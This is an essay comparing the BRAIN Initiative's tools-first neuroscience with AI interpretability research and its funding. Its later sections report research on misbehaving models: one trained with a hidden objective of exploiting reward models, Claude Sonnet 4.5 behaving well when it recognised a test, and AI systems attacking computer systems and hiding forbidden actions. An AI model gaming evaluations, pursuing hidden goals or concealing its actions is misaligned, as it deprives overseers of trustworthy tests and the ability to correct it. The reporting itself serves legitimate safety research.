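In NIH's *Reflecting on a decade of BRAIN*, Ngai collected the verdicts of directors of the institutes that share the programme. George Koob, who directs the alcohol institute, called the new chemical sensors a game-changer for research on drinking. Richard Hodes of the ageing institute pointed to cell atlases of Alzheimer's disease. Their views are useful because their scientists depend on the tools, but each director also helped to run the programme.

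Walter Koroshetz, who directed the neurology institute, described the BRAIN Initiative as a scientific revolution driven by tools, a category he borrowed from Freeman Dyson. Dyson distinguished revolutions driven by concepts, which explain old things in new ways, from those driven by tools, which discover new things that nobody has explained yet. By that definition, the programme could succeed and still leave nearly all of its discoveries unexplained.

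### The 2025 roadmap

In August 2025 the programme set out its plans for the next ten years in NIH's *Inventing the Future* (2025). It has four "innovation domains":

- a shared system for finding and combining the programme's data;
- treatments that act on chosen cells in a faulty circuit;
- faster movement of research from animals to people;
- NeuroAI, in which neuroscientists and AI researchers use each other's ideas.

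The first of these addresses a problem the programme itself created. Its archives hold nearly 12 petabytes of data in nine repositories with different formats and access rules. According to NIH, researchers spend more time preparing data than advancing science, and cannot discover important relationships between cells, wiring and behaviour while the data remain in separate repositories. The archives also depend on short-term grants, so their future is uncertain.

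The 2019 panel had warned of much of this. It found that few laboratories shared data effectively, and that many recorded basic facts such as an animal's age and strain only in notebooks. It recommended standard formats and a central server run by NIH. NIH had already begun a different system, with a separate archive for each type of data, which has advantages because electron-microscope images and recordings of spikes need different handling. The new plan is to link these archives, with common standards and a shared search tool due in its first two years. By then, researchers will have waited more than a decade for a basic way to use the programme's data together.

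The roadmap also moves towards medicine. BRAIN 2025 had left research on particular diseases to other NIH budgets, but two of the four new domains are largely about treatment. Only one of the five promised results is mainly about understanding: "fundamental principles of brain function" that would inform both neuroscience and AI. NIH doesn't say which principles, and the roadmap has no numerical targets like those of 2014, so a reviewer in 2035 will find it harder to judge whether the programme did what it promised.

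### The complaint about behaviour

John Krakauer, who studies movement at Johns Hopkins University, was a sharp critic of the enthusiasm for tools. NIH had invited him to BRAIN Initiative meetings, and he likened this to Maleficent being invited to Sleeping Beauty's birthday, according to Pocket's *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners*. "People think technology + big data + machine learning = science," he said. "And it's not."

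Krakauer and colleagues (2017) criticised a common style of experiment. Researchers switch off a group of neurons and conclude that they are necessary for a behaviour if it disappears, or switch them on and conclude that they are sufficient if it begins. Krakauer and his colleagues thought that such tests could identify the neurons involved without explaining what those neurons were doing. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2017), where co-author David Poeppel was a director, compared behaviour to software and the brain to hardware. On this view, neuroscientists were examining the hardware without first finding out what the software did.

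The critics also had a stake in the debate, since their own research starts with behaviour. Psychologists, who largely agreed with them, had one too. The Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?* noted that most psychologists would find the critics' message obvious, while neuroscientists immediately began arguing about it. It connected this divide to how the US government funds behavioural research.

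Two years later the BRAIN 2.0 panel accepted much of the criticism. It wrote that the brain evolved to control behaviour, so patterns of brain activity will be hard to understand without considering what the animal is doing. It judged the usual laboratory tasks too constrained to reveal much about how circuits work. In fiscal 2023 NIH began the fourth of its large projects, the Brain Behavior Quantification and Synchronization programme, which funds precise measurements of behaviour that researchers can synchronise with brain recordings. The critics don't deserve all the credit for this focus on behaviour, since the panel had traced its own interest in the subject to BRAIN 2025.

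The new programme addresses only part of the complaint. It makes behaviour easier to measure, but Krakauer and his co-authors wanted scientists to work out what an animal has to do before looking for the neurons responsible. In an interview with the podcast host Jim Rutt, Krakauer defined behaviour as goal-directed actions that suit an animal's natural life. A camera can record every movement of a mouse's paw without revealing the mouse's goal. The new measurements should still help, because a theory about an animal's goals needs accurate data on what it does.

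### The complaint about industrial science

The French neurophysiologist Yves Frégnac objected to how neuroscientists were organising their work. In *Big data and the industrialization of neuroscience* (*Science*, 2017), he questioned whether anyone had a safe route from huge data sets to an understanding of the brain. In the abstract of a related talk, published by the Freiburg research cluster BrainLinks-BrainTools (2018), he asked whether mass data collection and deep learning were the soundest way to make progress. In *"Big Data" and Industrialisation of Neurosciences* (2018), he recommended exploring many hypotheses in parallel and identifying the real bottlenecks before industrialising anything. In *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021), he complained about the public hype surrounding big-data projects.

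Much of Frégnac's criticism applies better to Europe's Human Brain Project, since his main example was the goal of simulating an entire human brain. The BRAIN Initiative never adopted that goal, and it spread its money over hundreds of projects.

One of Frégnac's worries does apply to the BRAIN Initiative. In *Technology is a useful servant but a dangerous master*, the neurobiologist Yehezkel Ben-Ari (2017) summarised Frégnac's article sympathetically and stressed that "megascience" draws funds away from other approaches without guaranteeing a breakthrough. This is probably too strong for American neuroscience as a whole, since the programme's planners meant it as a small addition to NIH's existing spending on brain research, but it is more plausible within the programme. The cell census was already set to receive far more than the theory grants, and after the 2024 cut, the large consortia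 stayed at the centre of NIH's plans while small laboratories lost a source of grants.

Adrienne Fairhall, a computational neuroscientist who served on the 2019 panel, made a related argument with more inside knowledge of the programme. She also co-wrote a 2020 article with Dulac, Maunsell and others that proposed mapping the whole mouse brain. She credited BRAIN money with raising the technical level of the whole field, and she thought the programme's main successes had come from grants to many separate laboratories.

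Fairhall argued that large projects favour measurable progress and are hard to redirect. A team that wants comparable data from many laboratories has to choose its methods early and keep to them, so it can't easily follow up a surprising result or adopt a better instrument. Its members may also start to think alike. She added that physicists can build one huge experiment to test one fundamental theory, but neuroscientists have no such theory and don't agree on which data set would transform their field. She warned that even the mouse wiring diagram would leave out the channels that shape each neuron's response and the chemicals that alter whole circuits. The experiments on signalling in worms later justified this caution.

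Fairhall proposed shared "brain observatories" instead, run somewhat like telescopes. Scientists anywhere could propose an experiment, and a central facility would train the animals, perform the surgery, make the recordings and send them the data. Small groups could use the most expensive equipment without giving up their own questions. The Allen Institute had already tested a limited version, called OpenScope, for research on vision. NIH's 2025 roadmap doesn't mention observatories. The idea deserved a larger trial, because it keeps the economies of scale of big science while letting many people choose the questions.

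### The shortage of cures

Nicole Rust, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked in *Elusive Cures* (2025) why decades of discoveries about the brain had led to so few cures. Her answer is that researchers have tended to look for chains of cause and effect in which they could find and repair a broken link. She argues that the brain is a complex system full of feedback, so a change in one place can alter the rest in ways that are hard to predict. The book is about brain research in general and doesn't evaluate the BRAIN Initiative itself.

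The 2019 panel had similarly described the brain as a nonlinear system with closed loops, and hoped to borrow from control theory, the mathematics of steering such systems. But it also hoped the cell census would lead to treatments aimed at particular cell types. That is most plausible for diseases such as Parkinson's, in which a known type of neuron dies. The panel left open whether depression, autism or schizophrenia are disorders of particular cells. If Rust is right, a better census may help less with those conditions than with Parkinson's.

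### Where insiders and critics agree

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks the tools failed. Krakauer and his co-authors called technology crucial, and Fairhall listed a decade of improvements in recording, sensors and software. The 2019 panel, Ngai and Fairhall all said that neuroscientists don't yet understand how the brain computes, and no one claims otherwise. The panel's and Ngai's statements are the most convincing because both had reasons to present the programme as a success.

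Every scientist interviewed for *In Silico*, a documentary about the European simulation project, said that we know nothing about the brain. Fairhall objected to that wording and replied that we know a lot, but that the knowledge is fragmented.

Officials treat the gap as a normal stage. In 2014 the planners expected the most serious advances in years six to ten. In 2019 the panel predicted that the most productive period was still to come, and in 2024 Ngai wrote that many amazing discoveries lay ahead. The 2025 roadmap allows another ten years for finding fundamental principles. But the critics think that more data alone won't close the gap and that the field needs to pay more attention to behaviour and theory.

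More time will help settle this only if someone says in advance what would count as an answer. The panel's proposal for a complete theory of one small nervous system comes closest to doing that. Researchers already have the worm's wiring diagram, recordings of nearly all its neurons and a map of how signals pass between many of them. If well-funded theorists could use these to predict a worm's behavior in situations they had not studied, that would be a good reason to collect the same data in larger animals. If they could not, it would be hard to justify studying a mouse's brain next, with its 100 million neurons.

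## How tools for understanding AI models have fared in tests

Gao and Ganguli pointed out that researchers who study artificial networks already have the complete access that neuroscientists want. Interpretability research therefore shows how a tools-first approach fares when access is not the obstacle. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the tool that attracted the most effort between 2023 and 2025. They did well on the measures their builders chose but usually did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. They have also helped researchers find things they weren't looking for.

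### What there is to explain

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to or subtracts from its numbers, and the final list determines which token the model predicts next. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations. Training adjusts the model's connections until its predictions are good. Programmers don't write the steps the model uses to make a prediction, so those steps come without a description.

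For decades most people assumed that neural networks were black boxes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Chris Olah as one of the first to try to study their inner workings systematically. Olah and others began with the neurons, the simple units inside each layer, and looked for what made each one respond. Some neurons responded to one recognizable thing, but many responded to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

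The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at once. If so, single neurons would be the wrong thing to study, and researchers would first need a tool to separate the patterns.

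### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train to copy a model's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies one to a model trained on recordings of neurons, gives the usual form. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, and a decoder uses z to build a copy of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

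x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The W's and b's are numbers that training sets. Each entry in z is called a latent, and each latent has a direction in W_dec, which is what it adds to the copy when it is active. Early SAEs learned by minimising

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity in the latents. A common later version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

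Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (3, 4), and the SAE has three latents. If the b's are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the latents get these values:

| Latent | Direction | Value for (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Law | (0, 1) | 4 |
| French law | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 |

With k = 1, TopK keeps only "French law", and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly. "French" and "law" together would also give a perfect copy, but under the older loss their penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ. Training with either method favours the single latent whether the model has a concept of French law or tracks the language and the subject separately, so in the second case the result is wrong.

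Researchers then have to work out what each latent means. Since an SAE can have millions of latents, they usually show a language model some passages that activate a latent, ask the model for a description, and test how well the description predicts where else the latent is active.

### Why laboratories scaled it up

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published a few weeks later, showed that many latents in small models had meanings people could recognise. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on its Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with up to about a million latents each.

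Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains that the company's researchers had hoped SAEs could give a readable version of any activation, which would make many other problems in the field much easier. That is a tools-first argument. Like the planners of the BRAIN Initiative, SAE researchers tracked their tool's progress with numbers. They plotted how accurately an SAE copied activations against how few latents it used, and tried to improve both.

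These numbers were hard to interpret. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's copy usually made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report this loss on a scale that made it look small. But an imperfect copy might still contain the concepts that matter, so researchers needed to test what SAEs could do.

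### Good scores on models that had learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models that had learned nothing. If the usual scores measure what a model has learned, they should be much lower for these models than for trained ones, but they did not distinguish the two.

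The team used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared the trained models with versions whose weights were random. For these versions, it either replaced each set of weights with noise of the same average and spread or used the models from before training. As a control, it fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so the input for a given word was different each time the word appeared.

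To score an SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe each one. They then marked tokens in new passages, some correctly and some not, and asked the language model to identify the correct marks using the description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions also resembled the trained model on several standard measures of copying accuracy. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower.

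A network with random weights still treats the same word in roughly the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. The description "fires on the word *river*" is then accurate but doesn't describe any learned computation. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent abstract concepts, while in random models they still mostly responded to only one or a few.

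Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on real models therefore do find something. But a high average interpretability score for their latents doesn't show that they have found what the model learned in training, just as neat tuning curves for the video-game chip's transistors didn't show what the transistors were for.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. The recovery rate in real language models could be higher or lower, because their activations may differ from artificial data in ways that matter. The more general finding is that an SAE can score well on reconstruction accuracy, the measure laboratories had been trying to improve, while missing most of the features in the data.

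### Simple probes as competitors

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property of the text, such as whether a headline made the front page. SAEs looked well suited to this. A probe trained on thousands of raw activations may learn coincidental patterns in its training data, and training it on a few meaningful SAE latents instead might help it learn the concept itself.

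In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied to the raw activations. They used 113 datasets and mainly tested the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those.

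The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They compared how well this person would do with and without SAE probes among the options. They didn't simply count the datasets on which an SAE probe did best because, with many SAEs to choose from, one will beat the alternatives on any given dataset by luck.

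With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and ended up slightly worse off on average. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more under harder conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class rare. SAE probes still brought no meaningful improvement, and they also didn't help in head-to-head tests where some training labels were wrong or the text changed between training and use.

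In one failure, a probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in sentences written in a different language from its training sentences. The probe used eight latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One was for mentions of living rooms, but another was for objects and materials in scientific experiments. The probe improved when it used only the most relevant latent. So the SAE had the right concept, but the procedure for choosing latents had also picked irrelevant ones.

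SAEs also seemed good at exposing mislabelled or biased datasets, until Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could do that too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well SAEs did on a task the company cared about, detecting users who want help with something harmful.

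The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Many of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The test set used jailbreaks that the detectors hadn't seen. It also included innocent requests that look dangerous, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a harmful text.

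An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. A detector that used about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activations instead of the originals. This probe also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost information the task needed. They left open whether this was a flaw in the SAE. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case an SAE could be working correctly while a probe does better by combining many concepts.

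The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. The team corrected this before the comparison, so some of the linear probe's success may be due to the SAEs, though Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the problem without them.

They considered their own result too weak to justify a change of direction by itself. But other groups had found similar failures when they used SAEs to steer models or to make them forget dangerous knowledge, and clear successes were rare and mostly involved simple concepts. The team therefore moved effort away from basic SAE research and suggested that the field as a whole had over-invested in it.

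The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, produced similar results. Part of it tests whether a method can locate a particular variable that a model uses in a task. A method that learns from examples of the variable did best, and SAE latents did no better than the model's unprocessed activations.

All these comparisons are limited to concepts that someone has already named, because a probe needs examples of the concept it is trained to detect. People use SAEs partly to find concepts nobody has thought to name.

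### Looking for a hidden objective

Anthropic's auditing game came closer to testing that use. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a model about errors in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others it had only been taught about, so it had picked up a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

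Four teams who did not know the model had a hidden objective examined it for anything worrying. Three of them found the objective using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

This is one of the better results for SAEs, because the auditors didn't know what they were looking for and their findings could be checked against a right answer. However, the successful teams also had the training data, and semantic search, which finds documents by meaning and needs no access to a model's internals, was a strong alternative. The game showed that an audit can work when auditors have enough access, but it gave much less evidence about how far that success depended on SAEs.

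Later work removed that advantage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sparse autoencoder's list of latents with ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

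On a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the probing study, was one of the tool's main developers.

The tool's readable descriptions can also mislead. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noted that it does not explicitly reward faithfulness. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the describing model can make up thoughts and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which claim. Because the descriptions can be wrong, the Anthropic team checked its case studies with other methods.

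### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Even a perfect list of concepts wouldn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on this in its Transformer Circuits Thread. One describes a method for tracing the steps behind a single response, and the other applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

Circuit tracing uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs. An SAE reproduces the activations at one point, while a transcoder imitates what a layer's neurons do to them. Both use only a few latents at a time. Researchers replace the original neurons with transcoders and calculate how strongly each active latent affects later ones. They then remove the weak links to get a diagram of a model circuit, the set of connected components behind one behaviour.

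When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for instance, the model first activated latents for Texas, which helped activate latents for Austin. When the researchers swapped in latents for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a readable label, because the diagram predicted what an intervention would do. It also shows whether the model takes the intermediate step or has just memorised the answer, which behaviour alone can't show. In another case, the researchers found that the model chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it.

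But the researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each diagram covers one prompt and describes the substitute network, which may work differently from the original. Google DeepMind's researchers counted the discovery of this kind of planning among the field's real successes, but saw no sign that the approximation error in such methods was going away.

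### Examining models before release

Interpretability has also affected the safety checks that companies run before releasing a model. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for the activity associated with that recognition. The team subtracted the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on a contrasting prompt. They used the difference as a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to or remove from a model's activations as it runs. When the team removed this vector, the model misbehaved in about 8% of tests.

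In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, named this as one of the cases that influenced his thinking. Company safety staff could no longer rely on a test, and people who knew how to work with a model's internals partly restored its usefulness without understanding much about how the model recognises a test. SAEs gave no better result than the single pair of prompts. Interfering with a model's activations can have side effects, so researchers still have to check whether the 8% is behaviour the model had been suppressing or an effect of the steering.

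During the checks on Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their sentence-based tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. SAEs were meant to provide this kind of information, but both audits relied on other methods.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata raised a more basic doubt about the SAE programme. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that superposition, an idea he had helped to introduce, was the wrong diagnosis. He and Olah had found an image model that seemed to store its concept of a car across unrelated dog-detecting neurons for later use. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination.

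Cammarata thinks most neurons that appear to have unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence. He also blames the appearance of unrelated jobs on design flaws in early image models and weak tools for studying neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

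Cammarata acknowledges that the exact percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how far to look into a neuron's weak responses. He works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and benefits if models are easier to understand than people thought.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output. Earlier work had mostly looked at what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the Gospels. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

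To read these contributions, they used the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic tool that estimates which words an activation will eventually make more likely. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described a more reliable version in *Circuits Updates*.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also used AI models' neurons to detect harmful text and to steer the models. Neurons chosen without any further training detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

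Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also reports that few neurons matter at any one moment. In the model they tested, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts active for each token raised the prediction error by just 2.9%. A pseudonymous researcher repeated the measurement on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), with the same limit on the rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token.

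That matters because a person trying to explain an answer has to follow each neuron involved, so the number of neurons matters more than the percentage. If Cammarata is right, researchers have spent several years building tools to untangle something that mostly wasn't tangled. They would also still have to work out how the neurons act together, just as listing the simple job of every transistor in the video-game chip didn't explain how the chip runs a game. The SAE results fit his view but don't prove it, since SAEs could also have failed because the tangle is real and they are bad at undoing it.

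### How researchers now divide

The argument over SAEs is now about what interpretability is for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up completely reverse-engineering models as its main aim. Nanda, once one of the best-known advocates of that aim, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of it is probably dead.

Under the new approach, researchers start from a problem that matters for safety and choose a measurable task on today's models as a proxy for it, such as finding a hidden goal or stopping a model from behaving differently when tested. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. They can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that would show whether the insight is real.

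The team based this on its own experience. By its own account, it learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could do what it hoped, because it was improving their copying accuracy without knowing how much accuracy was enough. It learned far more once it tried to use them. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering the unexpected and calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several", but it wants to judge that bet partly by results on tasks.

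The critical forum post argues that this standard will leave little room for work aimed at understanding. A method that looks inside a model takes a lot of resources, and if it has to beat less demanding methods that don't look inside, only work that improves the score will survive. The concern has some merit, since a basic discovery may have no use for years. But Google DeepMind's version of the standard allows for tasks that test understanding directly. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives someone can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it, and then test whether the prediction is right.

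A deeper disagreement is about how soon research needs to be useful. Google DeepMind's researchers want work that produces useful results within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the chance that AI will match human abilities in two to five years. Someone who expects such AI much later has more reason to fund slow, basic work. Cammarata's optimism supports the ambitious programme for a different reason. If neurons are readable and AI agents can run the experiments, full explanations may not be so far off.

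Anthropic's team kept the ambitious goal for longer. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had also changed course over the past year. Its main project had been to explain models completely by breaking them into components. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing a model's thinking at several levels of detail.

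Lindsey's reasons concern the models more than the failures of any tool. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Until now, they could often read its written reasoning. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, investigators may be able to find it only in the activations.

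## What the record suggests for funding interpretability tools

Governments and charities now pay for interpretability research alongside the AI companies. Their budgets are small compared with the BRAIN Initiative's, and most of their grants last one to three years. Several now set conditions that NIH's programme lacked, such as blind tests.

### Who pays at the end of 2026

Most of the best-known interpretability tools came from companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Goodfire. These companies don't appear to publish what they spend on this work.

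The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Researchers use it to run experiments on the internals of large models that their universities can't afford to host. NDIF is now open and free to use. According to a listing on Granted AI, a grants website, users need an educational affiliation and must submit a short statement of what they plan to do.

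The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a research programme on interpretability, the control of AI systems, and their resistance to attack. DARPA, the military research agency that also helped launch the BRAIN Initiative, announced the programme, AI Forge, with NSF in June 2026. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), sets five challenges in interpretability, to be revised every six months.

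DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities, describes planned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The cap for the first round was $1.5 million, according to the AI Forge forum's website. Each university can submit one proposal per round, its lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and the results should carry a permissive open-source licence. Nearly 130 universities responded to the notice, but in August the forum's site still listed no active projects.

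Britain's main fund covers AI alignment in general. The UK AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* reports more than £27 million for over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. AI companies also contribute, with £5.6 million coming from OpenAI. The UK government promised a second round in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the institute later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

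The charity Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to spend roughly $40 million on a call for technical AI safety research that includes interpretability, according to Granted AI. That would be a large increase from 2024, when it gave around $12 million to technical alignment work, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, ran a pilot call for tools that detect and correct deception by language models. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists the pilot grants at $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years. A broader Schmidt Sciences call on trustworthy AI offered up to $5 million per project.

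Funding from the NSF, the British government and Coefficient Giving adds up to about $85 million, spread over several years and mostly not reserved for interpretability. The BRAIN Initiative received almost four times as much in 2025 alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that the US government should invest more in this research and favour interpretable systems when it buys AI.

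### How researchers have compared the two fields

Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists ways in which interpretability research is easier than neuroscience. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, repeat an experiment exactly, and read off the strength of every connection. They can also all study the same network, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to any particular neuron. Some networks are also simpler because they reuse the same neurons across an image. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of the image model InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct ones.

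Neuroscience and interpretability use many of the same methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a linear probe is essentially what brain-imaging researchers call multi-voxel pattern analysis, which reads information from activity across many small volumes of brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recommends that interpretability researchers borrow more methods from neuroscience.

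The Transmitter's *Trading places* is more pessimistic, arguing that the methods run into the same limits in AI models as in brains, even with full access. In the worst case, the number of experiments needed to understand a network completely grows exponentially with its size. Twenty components can be switched off in about a million combinations, and 40 in about a trillion. Researchers can often rule out most combinations, but faster computers alone won't solve a problem that grows this quickly. Experiments can also lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network.

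*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how hard such experiments are to interpret. When neuroscientists temporarily silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, they disrupt its singing at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. Similarly, when researchers disable a language model's attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, later components can partly make up for the loss. Language models therefore share the spare capacity that Sejnowski thought made brains unlike the video-game chip.

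Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers in both fields need to separate claims about whether a component contains some information, whether the network uses it, what the component does with it, and how the components work together. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) similarly argues that many interpretability studies locate a component that affects behaviour and treat that as an explanation. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, observes that brain recording improved greatly over a decade, but researchers still lacked a theory linking neural activity to intelligent behaviour.

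These authors compare methods and explanations, not funding programmes, so the lessons for funders below are my inferences from the BRAIN record. There is a serious objection to each.

### Testing tools before scaling them

A funder should ask for tests on systems with known answers before paying to scale up a tool. NIH's planners set their recording targets three years before Jonas and Kording published the chip study. In AI, companies scaled SAEs to millions of latents before anyone published the tests on random networks and artificial data. Those tests could have come first, since they mostly needed small models and artificial data.

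Schmidt Sciences has gone further than most funders here. *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences* asks for tools that outperform simpler baselines, and says meaningful progress may lead to a much larger investment. Schmidt Sciences has also planned a blinded competition in which teams must find deceptive behaviour they haven't been told about.

The objection is that a test system may be unlike the real one. A tool that recovers planted features from artificial data could still fail on a large model, and one that fails on a chip might work on a brain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Interpretability* agenda adds a related worry, that future models may have concepts people find alien, and suggests trying tools on chess programs that play better than any human. Funders can limit the damage from a bad test by using several tests and requiring them only when a team asks for money to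 scale up, not for small exploratory grants.

### Paying for users and setting questions

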